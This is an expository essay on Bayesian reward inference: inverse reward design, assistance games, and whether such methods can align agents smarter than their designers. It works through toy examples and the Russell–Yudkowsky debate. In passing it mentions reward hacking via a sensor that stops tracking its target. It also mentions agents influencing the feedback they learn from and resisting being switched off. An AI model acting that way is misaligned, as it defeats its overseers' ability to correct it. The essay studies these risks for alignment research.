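# Whether Bayesian reward inference can align agents far smarter than their designers

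## How an agent infers the intended reward from the written one

Bayesian reward inference is a method for building artificial agents that treat the objective their designers wrote down as evidence about the objective the designers intended. These agents are mostly robots, though the mathematics covers any program that chooses actions. They get their goals from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can bring about, with higher numbers for better situations. A designer writes the rule, and a planning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. This is much easier than programming every movement by hand, but the algorithm doesn't take into account anything the designer leaves out of the rule.

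Designers leave things out of the written reward because what people want is usually too complicated to write down exactly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this premise and uses the standard setup, which has two rewards. The *intended reward* (called the "true reward" in many papers) expresses the designer's preferences and is unknown to the agent. The *proxy reward* is an approximation of it that the agent receives. An agent that optimises the proxy as though it were the intended reward does well where the two lead to the same behaviour, and can do very badly elsewhere.

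### Alice's robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't account for.

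Alice's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of a route, such as the metres of dirt or grass it crosses. If $\phi$ is the list of feature totals for a route and $w$ is the list of weights, the route's reward is $w^\top\phi$. The robot may have a lava detector whose weight is zero or arbitrary, or it may have no detector and a terrain classifier that gives lava a meaningless label. In either case, a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive into lava.

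Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose asking what reward Alice would have written if she hated lava. She tested her reward only on maps without lava, where a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it send the robot along the same routes. She could easily have written the same reward in both cases, so the zero she gave lava is no evidence that lava is fine. People routinely interpret each other this way. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The researchers take this idea from the study of language and apply it to reward functions, with the designer as the speaker.

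### The update, step by step

To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs a list of *candidate rewards* and a *prior*, the probability of each candidate before the robot sees the proxy. It also needs a *likelihood*, the probability that a designer who intended a given candidate would have written that proxy. This likelihood is a model of the designer, so "designer model" is a clearer name. The robot multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate given the proxy.

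*Inverse reward design* is the problem of computing that posterior from a proxy and the training world for which the designer wrote it. The designer model rests on one assumption, that designers tend to write proxies which lead to good behaviour in training, where "good" means good by the intended reward:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

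Here $\tilde w$ stands for the proxy's weights, $w^*$ for the intended weights, $\tilde M$ for the training world and $\xi$ for a route. $\pi$ describes which routes the robot takes when it follows the proxy in training (nearly the best ones, with a little randomness). The exponent is a number $\beta$ times the average intended reward the robot would earn by following the proxy in training. A proxy that leads to more intended reward is exponentially more likely to be the one Alice wrote.

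Suppose, as a toy case, that the training map offers two routes to the target, 6 metres of dirt or 4 metres of grass. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the robot always takes the better route and that Alice had only two proxies to choose from, one for each route. She wrote the one that sends the robot over the dirt. Each of three candidates for the intended reward has a prior probability of one third.

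| Candidate | Weights per metre (dirt, grass, lava) | Likelihood, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to lava | −1, −2, 0 | 0.881 | 50% | 39% |
| Hates lava | −1, −2, −100 | 0.881 | 50% | 39% |
| Prefers grass | −2, −1, 0 | 0.0003 | 0.02% | 22% |

For a designer who dislikes grass, as in two of the candidates, the dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −8, so Alice's choice of proxy makes sense. For someone who prefers grass, the dirt route scores −12 and the grass route −4, so writing that proxy would have been a serious mistake.

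The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the robot assumes that Alice chose her proxy well. At $\beta = 0$ the robot treats her choice as random, so the posterior equals the prior. As $\beta$ grows, the model approaches a designer who never errs. The grass-loving hypothesis still has a probability of 22% at $\beta = 0.1$, but is close to zero at $\beta = 1$. No value of $\beta$ separates the lava-hating and lava-indifferent hypotheses in the first two rows. They predict the same behaviour in training, so they have the same likelihood, and the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds.

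The likelihoods in the table come from a division. For the first row, $e^{-6}$ is the raw score of the proxy Alice wrote, and $e^{-6}+e^{-8}$ is the total over both proxies she could have written. That total is the *normalising constant*, and in general it depends on the candidate:

$$P(w = w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)\,d\tilde w$$

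where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature total of the behaviour that a proxy $\tilde w$ produces in training. It is tempting to drop $\tilde Z$ as bookkeeping, and it would be a mistake. Take a fourth candidate that agrees with the first on everything but adds 10 points for reaching the target, which both routes do. Its raw score is $e^{10}$ times higher, so without the division it would end up about 22,000 times as probable as its twin, although Alice's choice of proxy says nothing at all in its favour. With the division, the factor appears above and below the line and cancels. In words, a candidate earns credit only if Alice's proxy did well *compared with the other proxies she might have written*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version: adding a constant to the features in the training world leaves the posterior unchanged.

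$\tilde Z$ is very hard to compute. It covers every proxy Alice could have written, usually infinitely many, and scoring each one requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. The 2017 paper offers two shortcuts.

One is to sample. Draw a finite number of proxies, plan once for each, and add up their exponentiated scores. The team found that it helped to include in the sum the behaviour that is best for the candidate under consideration. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, suggests why: in a sum of exponentials the largest term does most of the work, and that behaviour supplies the largest term. (The dissertation also restores an exponential that the 2017 formula lacks.)

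The other shortcut replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes, and raises it to the power $\beta$. The likelihood then becomes

$$\left(\frac{\exp(w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\int\exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}$$

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood that an existing method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assigns to one demonstration by a nearly optimal expert whose route has feature totals $\tilde\phi$. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of independent demonstrations, so the exponent $\beta$ has the same effect as $\beta$ identical demonstrations. The robot works out how Alice's proxy would make it behave in training, then infers her intended reward as if she had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. Raising $\beta$ from 5 to 50 therefore makes the robot count the proxy as ten times as much evidence, even though Alice still wrote only one reward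 function.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over different types of terrain, including target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square and compared it with that of a robot that optimised the proxy. The robot using inference sampled rewards from its posterior and chose routes by their worst score among the samples, so uncertainty about lava's reward was enough to make it avoid lava.

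Two versions gave the robot convenient features. In one, it had a direct lava indicator, but the proxy's weight on that indicator was uninformative. In the other, it had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test maps lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. This second version imitates *reward hacking*, where an agent exploits a measurement that no longer tracks what it was supposed to measure. A robot that takes its proxy literally heads for squares that look like the target to the sensor named in the proxy. The inferring robot has no reason to prefer either sensor, since a reward written on either would have produced the same training behaviour, so it heads for squares where the two agree.

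In the harder versions, the robot no longer received terrain labels. Each square instead produced a 50-dimensional observation drawn from a distribution specific to its terrain, so no input was dedicated to lava. The proxy reward was +1 for target squares, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the "raw observations" condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled observations of these three familiar terrains. In the "classifier features" condition, they trained a classifier to distinguish the three terrains and defined the reward on its output.

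The inferring robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one in the two simple versions, and nearly as well with raw observations. With classifier features, every method did considerably worse. A classifier that has only three terrain categories must label lava as one of them, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava square on the map as a target. The information that would have marked the square as strange is lost before the inference starts. The paper presents these results as bars on a chart without printed values, so readers can rank the methods but not compare them much more precisely.

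The experiment matters a good deal historically because it showed that a robot can avoid a hazard its designer forgot, but it is thin evidence about harder cases. No human designer took part. The researchers wrote the proxy rewards themselves, left lava out on purpose, and chose the planning method after comparing several on the two simple versions. I think the classifier result deserves by far the most attention, because real robots mostly see the world through learned categories.

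### Later versions of the method

Most follow-up work keeps the designer model and looks for ways to give it more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy for each training world. If the proxies are independent given the intended reward, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods, and the posterior puts more weight on rewards that explain all the proxies together. They ran user studies with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase, a table and a person. Compared with tuning one reward for all the worlds at once, writing them separately took 51.4% less time on average and scored 84.6% higher on ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less *regret* (the intended reward that an agent loses by planning with the wrong one) on new maps.

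Some of that gain could have come from the inference rather than the separate proxies, so the team also ran the inference on the single jointly tuned reward. That helped, but the separate proxies still did better. Their advantage was clearest when each world contained three or four of the five terrain types, and it disappeared when each contained two or all five. The studies make both methods look better than they are, because participants saw the desired route on screen and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted.

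*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the agent ask the designer questions. In its example, Alice is writing a reward function for a flight-booking assistant. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She then adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she is finished. She has forgotten overnight flights, and ordinary inverse reward design can't recover the omission because it learns only that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight one. She picks the first, and the agent learns something about overnight flights by comparing two options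 she would never have chosen on her own.

In simulations, small questions of this kind overtook the original method after as few as five answers. But the simulated designers answered according to the same formula that the agent used to interpret them, with the same $\beta$ of 0.5, so the experiments show how well the questions work when the designer model is exactly right. In one test, the intended reward contained interactions between features while the agent considered only simple weighted sums, and the agent grew confident even though its regret stayed high. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that their questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that never occurs in training, such as lava.

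In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new training environments. It searches a large set of possible environments for the one where it expects to learn most about the intended reward from the designer's response, then shows it to the designer and asks for a revised proxy reward. In a simplified driving task, where a car had to merge into the leftmost lane, this exposed more difficult cases and improved the reward faster than waiting for failures. He and Dragan note that the robot remains open to unanticipated failures if deployment differs drastically from every environment in the set.

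Adding more evidence can also introduce conflicts. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a case where Alice says she wants avocado toast but her past choices point to cake. If the model behind either source is wrong, every candidate reward makes one of the two observations very improbable, and normalising these small probabilities is likely to produce a useless posterior. The paper's algorithm instead uses a broader distribution over rewards, which covers behaviour in between what the two sources recommend but somewhat limits how much the agent can usefully do.

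### Learning from behaviour, and learning together

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is an older method related to inverse reward design. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour (a constant reward fits any behaviour), so a method needs some way to choose among them or to consider them all. The Bayesian version, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, considers them all by computing a posterior over rewards. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a principled treatment of the ambiguity, but adds that the prior must be chosen carefully to suit what the true reward is likely to look like. Bayesian inverse reinforcement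 learning differs from inverse reward design only in that the agent observes a person's actions rather than a reward function that a person wrote.

An *assistance game* drops the assumption that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over the possible rewards. Throughout the game, it aims to make the human's reward high, and it learns what that involves as the two of them act. It doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so watching people fetch coffee in the morning should not make it want coffee.

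Because both players gain when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach it, even if that means doing something that wouldn't be best if she were working alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she'd make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as expert behaviour, with no prior leaning either way, will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but a robot that interprets this as teaching makes 50 of each, worth 50. Computing such strategies is hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential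 factor and relaxes the requirement that the human be rational.

### What "far smarter than its designers" means

In Lavaland, Alice can name every terrain but one, and she can tell from a map whether the robot's route is good. The formula depends on both abilities. Someone has to choose the features, or at least the raw measurements that stand in for them, and the designer model assumes that the designer can tell roughly how well her proxy performs in training. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell expects a misspecified objective to do more harm as AI systems improve, because people will put more capable systems in positions where mistakes matter more, and because those systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

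An agent is far smarter than its designers, in the sense that matters here, when it finds plans and concepts that they could neither list in advance nor check afterwards. Greater speed alone doesn't create this problem. If a planner compares a billion routes across Alice's map, she can still look at the winning route and see that it crosses the lawn. But suppose an agent proposes a new industrial process whose effects depend on quantities that Alice has no words for. She never gave those quantities a weight, and no training world she examined was chosen with them in mind. If the agent shows her the plan and asks whether she approves, she may not be able to tell whether she does.

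## Whether reward inference solves the specification problem or only relocates it

Alice's robot avoids lava because of a formula that people wrote. Designers turned to inference because they couldn't write the right reward. Sceptics of value learning object that this leaves them roughly where they began, since they now have to specify the right inference method.

### The argument premise by premise

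In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The candidate rewards, the prior, the designer model and the data together fix what a Bayesian agent ends up pursuing.
2. People write the candidate rewards, the prior and the designer model.
3. Nobody should count on people who can't write the right reward to write these correctly.
4. So the error comes back one step earlier, in the inference instead of the reward.

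The opening premise is close to a restatement of Bayes' rule. (Strictly, it should also list the rule that turns a posterior into actions, which people write too.) A more powerful agent can compute the posterior more accurately and collect more data, but that doesn't change how it interprets the data. In the toy case with the dirt and grass routes, the candidate that prefers grass had a probability of 0.02% at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = -1$, the robot expects designers to write proxies that serve them badly, and the same candidates, prior and proxy give that candidate a probability of 81%. Nobody would choose that designer model on purpose, but it shows how much of the conclusion comes from the model rather than the evidence.

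In support of the second premise, Stuart Armstrong points out in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that preferences aren't simply facts about the universe. An agent needs "bridging assumptions" to infer what a person wants from what she does. Someone who orders Sichuan hot pot, says she enjoyed it and recommends it to her friends probably likes it. Her praise is much weaker evidence if she owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. It is also weaker, for a different reason, if the owner is her child. The agent can't learn to adjust for such motives by watching her unless it already has some way of interpreting what it sees.

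Researchers still supply these parts themselves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know the starting distribution over goals, as is standard for assistance games, and the human's policy determines how likely each of her actions is under each goal. Designers can get some of this from data. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft without knowing which house they have in mind. They built their model of the human player by imitation learning and drew the goals from a dataset of houses. They still chose the dataset, the learning method and the form of the reward, so the premise holds if "write" includes deciding what to learn from.

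Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, sets out the argument that reward inference only relocates the specification problem. He does so while describing a dispute between Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which develops assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doubts that they will work. Alexander asks what an agent would find if it looked for his preferences. Electric current through his brain's reward centre would produce the strongest neural signs of reward. His behaviour that day suggested that he liked writing and deleting articles while frowning. He sometimes wants a thing under one description and opposes it under another, and on his worst days he has wished that the world didn't exist. Whoever programs the agent has to decide which of these count. Inference was supposed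 to spare people from having to hard-code his preferences correctly the first time, but someone must now do that for the rules that determine his preferences.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the related objection that an agent in an assistance game is unsure which utility function a person has but assumes she has one. Taken literally, that assumption is less damaging than it sounds, because some function can fit everything she does, but that function may not express what she values. Armstrong observes that wanting food when hungry and refusing it when full can count as a single fixed reward that mentions hunger. Rohin Shah, who worked on assistance games as a graduate student at CHAI, agrees in his reply to Armstrong that a complicated enough reward can reproduce any behaviour.

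### Russell's square root

In a reply that Alexander published, Russell gives the example of someone asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head. They can't, so they write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct. Russell argues that, by Alexander's reasoning, this person has only moved the problem up a level. So has everyone who ever wrote a program, which would mean that computer science has never made any progress.

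One such algorithm fits on a line. To find the root of $N$, start from any positive guess $x$ and keep replacing it with the average of $x$ and $N/x$:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x + \frac{N}{x}\right)$$

For $N = 100$ and a first guess of 1, this gives 50.5, 26.2, 15.0, 10.8, 10.03 and 10.00005. The same rule works for a trillion-digit number, whose root has half a trillion digits. Once the guess is close, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits, so about forty steps would take it from one correct digit to all of them.

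The example refutes the third premise as a general principle, because people who can't produce an answer can sometimes write a rule that produces it. Russell's case for assistance games depends on this being true of human values. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that because people can't necessarily articulate their values, they must build machines that respond to those values "whatever they are". He would have the machine aim only to realise human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

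He hasn't become any more hopeful about writing the answer down directly. In an October 2026 interview, reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that building machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he says that no single performance measure can include everything that matters, and he favours a framework in which the AI is never completely certain of its goal. That framework makes the designer's task easier than Alexander's description suggests, because she only needs a rule that keeps the agent learning in roughly the right direction, not one that recovers her values exactly.

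### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He writes in the same exchange that a rule able to learn all of human preference correctly is almost certainly much simpler than human preference itself. By "simpler" he means lower in *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. He had explained why in 2017, in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*: all the complexity of human values must already be present in human brains, so a program that takes people as its input doesn't have to contain it. The square-root rule is short for the same reason, since it only extracts the half-trillion digits from $N$.

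He denies that anyone knows such a rule, or that it must be as simple as a formula someone could write in twenty lines of code. If somebody tries to state one in English, he expects it either to be too vague to mean anything or to have a fatal consequence that he can point out. His 2017 page makes the same complaint about much smaller jobs. One is to develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make a single strawberry, and then stop, with as few side effects as possible. Nobody, he wrote, had proposed satisfactory pseudocode for identifying even that task from the information an AI could reasonably get. (He and Russell also disagree about whether a reward that is 0.1% wrong would do, and about whether the agent would let people switch it off.)

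So the two agree that a short rule probably exists, but Yudkowsky objects that a short rule can still be hard to find. A rule of 1,000 bits would fit in about two lines of text, but there are roughly $10^{301}$ strings of that length. Whether people can find the right one depends on how much it has to contain, how much error it can tolerate, and whether they would recognise it.

### How much people have to write

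Reward inference clearly reduces how much designers must specify by hand. Alexander himself describes a babysitting robot with orders to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stay. A robot that learns from her behaviour stays, even though nobody wrote an exception for fires.

Laidlaw and colleagues show the same saving in a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, which nobody had to list. Earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20. The reward gives +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one, and the assistant infers the intended house from the human's actions. The team paired it with a simulated builder on houses the assistant hadn't seen in training. Alone, the builder placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house on average.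 With the assistant, the builder needed 158 such actions and the pair completed 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

Minecraft is a favourable case because the researchers knew in advance that every goal is a grid of blocks, so they couldn't leave the right form of reward off the list. A large part of what people don't know about human values is their form. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that if people valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain, it would be fairly easy to predict how they would value a new outcome. Human values seem messier than any such principle, and the paper argues that generalising them becomes a more severe problem as the agent grows more capable. That is plausible, since a more capable agent can bring about outcomes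 unlike any that people have judged before.

The kind of difficulty the designer has also matters. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, assume that a person could in principle write a program expressing her own preferences if she had enough time. With almost no time, she is uncertain which program she would write, which they call *specification uncertainty*. If that is her only difficulty, a rule that writes the program for her is a clear gain. Alexander's difficulty is different, because no amount of time spent writing down his preferences will tell him whether his best self or his actual self should count. Someone has to decide that, and a short rule contains the decision just as a long reward function would.

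### Whether evidence corrects the mistakes

The square-root rule can recover from a bad first guess. If it starts at a million instead of 1, it still arrives at 10 after some extra steps. But it can't correct a mistake in the rule itself. If the programmer divides by 3 instead of 2, it settles on 7.07 from every starting point, and running it longer only calculates that wrong answer to more decimal places.

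Bayesian inference has much the same weakness. Enough relevant evidence overcomes a poor prior if the prior gives the truth some probability. But the evidence affects the posterior only through the designer model. In the toy case with $\beta = -1$, five independent choices of the same kind would raise the probability of the grass-loving candidate from 81% to 99.995%.

Russell's defence mostly concerns the prior. He describes an agent that begins with a weak prior and gradually converges, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He says an agent could be certain of a terrible reward only if someone had given every better reward a probability of zero. Rohin Shah, reviewing Russell's book *Human Compatible* in the Alignment Newsletter, reports that its remedy is to give no hypothesis zero probability and to expand the set of hypotheses when the existing ones explain the data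 badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle, though it may take too much computation, and he doesn't see how it would handle preferences that change.

A well-designed agent would also have strong reasons to keep looking for evidence. Shah argues that an agent with a billion years ahead of it should spend a thousand years, a millionth of its time, on a single bit of information about the reward if that bit has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. Yudkowsky replies to Russell that an agent stops looking when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, which can happen long before it is certain. With any rule that people now know how to state, he expects the agent's best estimate at that point to be far from what they value.

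Alexander doesn't pick a winner, but he thinks the two men disagree about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. That is most likely to happen in the designer model. A robot can notice that something is wrong by checking how well any of its candidate rewards explains a person's behavior, and it can learn less from that behavior when none explains it well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops this check and describes its limits. A rich enough set of candidates may always contain one that fits, so a single demonstration won't reveal the problem. Even when the check finds a poor fit, it can't distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of the human.

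Armstrong argues that being smarter doesn't help here. Suppose the agent learns that a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more if someone had already given it to her. If the agent assumes that she knows her own reward and is trying to communicate it, it must find a reward that explains both facts, and one that fits makes heroin good for her once someone has forced it on her. An agent that can predict everything she would say in every situation gains nothing from hearing her object, because it has already taken her objection into account. To see that she would want to avoid being talked into things, it would need the account of human preferences that it was supposed to infer. Shah grants the main point, replying that updating on all reward functions while assuming that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe", and that writing down an assistance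 game doesn't automatically produce safety. Armstrong's case shows that errors in a designer model won't necessarily shrink as the agent learns more, though it doesn't show that every such error is fatal.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

The programmer who divided by 3 can discover the mistake in seconds by squaring 7.07, which gives about 50. This check requires no knowledge of how the algorithm works and is far easier than finding the root. Russell's comparison also includes a proof that the algorithm is correct, which is possible only because mathematicians can define a square root in a few words. There is no such definition of the right reward for an inferred reward to satisfy, and if people could state one precisely, they would already have solved most of the problem.

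Asking people whether they approve is the obvious substitute, but it only gives the agent more evidence of the kind it was already using, and both the people and the agent can spoil that evidence. Yudkowsky points out that people make mistakes about complicated questions, that some plans go wrong in ways nobody notices until too late, and that an agent may be able to influence the signal it is learning from. He also considers letting the AI learn the inference rule itself, but says that unless the rule has a compact form people can read, they would have little reason to trust that good behaviour during development will continue afterwards. For example, the rule "something good just happened if the humans smiled" could pass many small tests.

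This difficulty is easy to miss in experiments because the experimenters know the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues could count the correct blocks in their simulated games because each game had a recorded goal house. Outside the laboratory, developers can still make partial checks. In the September 2026 NDTV interview *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell argues that developers should release a system only after showing that it has the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers must. A list of such properties can be much shorter than a description of everything people value, and some of the properties are testable. Passing the tests would show that the agent avoids certain failures, but its inferred reward could still be wrong about everything the list leaves out.

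Russell's analogy is weakest here. The third premise is false as a general claim about answers and rules, and it looks too pessimistic about a broad prior, since evidence can often correct it. The premise is much more plausible for the designer model, where a mistake can persist however much evidence accumulates and nobody has an independent way to detect it.

### Shah's "math poetry"

Shah takes a position between the two. He calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and compares them with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Assistance games express a similar idea in equations rather than English, but in Shah's view neither proposal tells anyone how to build a safe AI. If designers got the candidate rewards and the model of human behaviour exactly right, the agent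 would behave very well, and he doesn't mind that it would end up optimising a fixed reward. But designers don't know how to get them right, so he doesn't count the framework as a solution.

Shah's other reservation is about where the equations would go in a deep learning system. Training searches for a program that performs well on the examples, and that program does the reasoning. Programmers don't write it, so they have no obvious place to put a prior or a designer model. Many programs could behave identically on the training examples, and only some of them would reason about what people want in the way an assistance game describes. Shah would be much keener on the approach if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search.

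Russell argued against Alexander that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. His example was the game-playing program AlphaZero, which still uses an older technique, searching a tree of possible moves. AssistanceZero gives his argument some support. It extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts the human's actions and the rewards, and its search uses those predictions to plan while the goal is still uncertain. However, Yudkowsky had already accepted that such systems can pursue clearly defined goals in environments their programmers fully understand, and building a house in Minecraft is such a goal.

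Russell also doubts that today's methods will lead to the systems that worry him. In *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away* (Hindustan Times, February 2026), he rejects the idea that scaling up language models will produce real intelligence. If he is right, designers may yet get an architecture with explicit components for a prior and a model of the designer. If capable agents instead keep coming from training alone, as Shah thought possible when he reviewed *Human Compatible*, designers will also need a way to make a trained network carry out the inference.

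## The prior and the list of candidate rewards

Even if designers get an architecture that uses a prior, they still have to specify the prior. They choose the features, which determine what the agent can take into account, and the form of the reward, which determines how the features combine into a score. These two choices produce the list of candidate rewards. In Lavaland, for example, the form was a weighted sum, so each candidate was a different set of weights on the same features. The designers also choose the prior probability of each candidate.

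Any reward that isn't on the list has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no observation can raise that probability. By contrast, a candidate that starts at one in a billion needs only about 30 observations that each double its odds to become as probable as all the others combined. Designers rarely assign zeros on purpose, but if Alice never thinks of a feature, every reward that depends on it gets a zero.

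Evidence can override most of what designers put into a prior, with two exceptions. A candidate reward given zero probability stays at zero however much evidence the agent collects, and candidates that predict the same evidence keep the same odds relative to each other. For example, evidence from a map without lava can't change the odds between a reward that penalizes lava and an otherwise identical one that ignores it.

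### Lava in colour values

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the intended reward. In their test world, for example, if the robot's features were the red, green and blue values of each square instead of its terrain type, probably no linear reward would represent what Alice wants.

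The paper leaves it there, but the arithmetic is short. Its maps show targets in yellow, grass in green, dirt in brown and lava in red. On a screen, pure yellow is pure red plus pure green, so a weighted sum of colour values must satisfy

$$r(\text{target}) = r(\text{lava}) + r(\text{grass})$$

Suppose Alice wants +1 for the target, −0.2 for grass and −100 for lava. With those values for grass and lava, the equation sets the target at −100.2, whatever the weights. The problem is worse if she designs the reward in a world without lava. A candidate that gives the target +1 and grass −0.2 must give lava +1.2, the highest reward of any terrain.

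These particular values don't matter much. If brown is 0.6 red and 0.3 green, then

$$r(\text{lava}) - r(\text{dirt}) = \tfrac{1}{7}\big[r(\text{target}) - r(\text{dirt})\big] + \tfrac{4}{7}\big[r(\text{dirt}) - r(\text{grass})\big]$$

for every linear reward, even one with a constant added. Any candidate that prefers the target to dirt and dirt to grass, as Alice does, therefore prefers lava to dirt. In the original experiments the robot avoided lava because its candidates disagreed about it. Here all the candidates that fit Alice's preferences agree, so a robot that plans for the worst of them still drives into the lava.

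The linear form goes wrong because it generalises from a few colours to all of them. A more flexible form, such as a table with a separate number for each colour, would fix this by not generalising at all. The training world wouldn't determine the entry for red, so a cautious robot would avoid red. But with the usual 256 levels of red, green and blue, the table would have about 16.8 million entries, and the robot couldn't infer anything about one shade of brown from learning that Alice likes the shade next to it.

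### Growing confidence in the closest wrong candidate

An agent with a bad list of candidate rewards usually doesn't stay uncertain. Suppose Alice steers a robot to its target by remote control every morning, over either dirt or grass. She doesn't mind it crossing dry grass, but it churns up the lawn when the grass is wet, so on wet mornings she steers it over the dirt. Three mornings in four are wet. The robot has no moisture sensor, and its list has only two candidates, each with a prior probability of one half. Under the first, Alice dislikes grass and would choose dirt 80% of the time. Under the second, she doesn't care and would choose dirt 50% of the time.

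| Mornings observed | Dirt, grass | "Dislikes grass" | "Doesn't care" | "Dislikes wet grass" (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 15, 5 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 40 | 30, 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 75, 25 | 99.9996% | 0.0004% | 0% |
| 120, the last 20 all dry | 75, 45 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0% |

Each dirt morning multiplies the odds of "dislikes grass" by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each grass morning multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Four typical mornings therefore multiply the odds by $1.6^3 \times 0.4 \approx 1.64$, and after a hundred mornings they are about 230,000 to 1. The robot then expects to gain almost nothing by asking Alice what she prefers, because it expects to know the answer already. Twenty dry mornings in a row then make it nearly certain of the other candidate, which is also wrong.

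The general result comes from Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. It measures how far a candidate's predictions $q$ are from the actual frequencies $p$ by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

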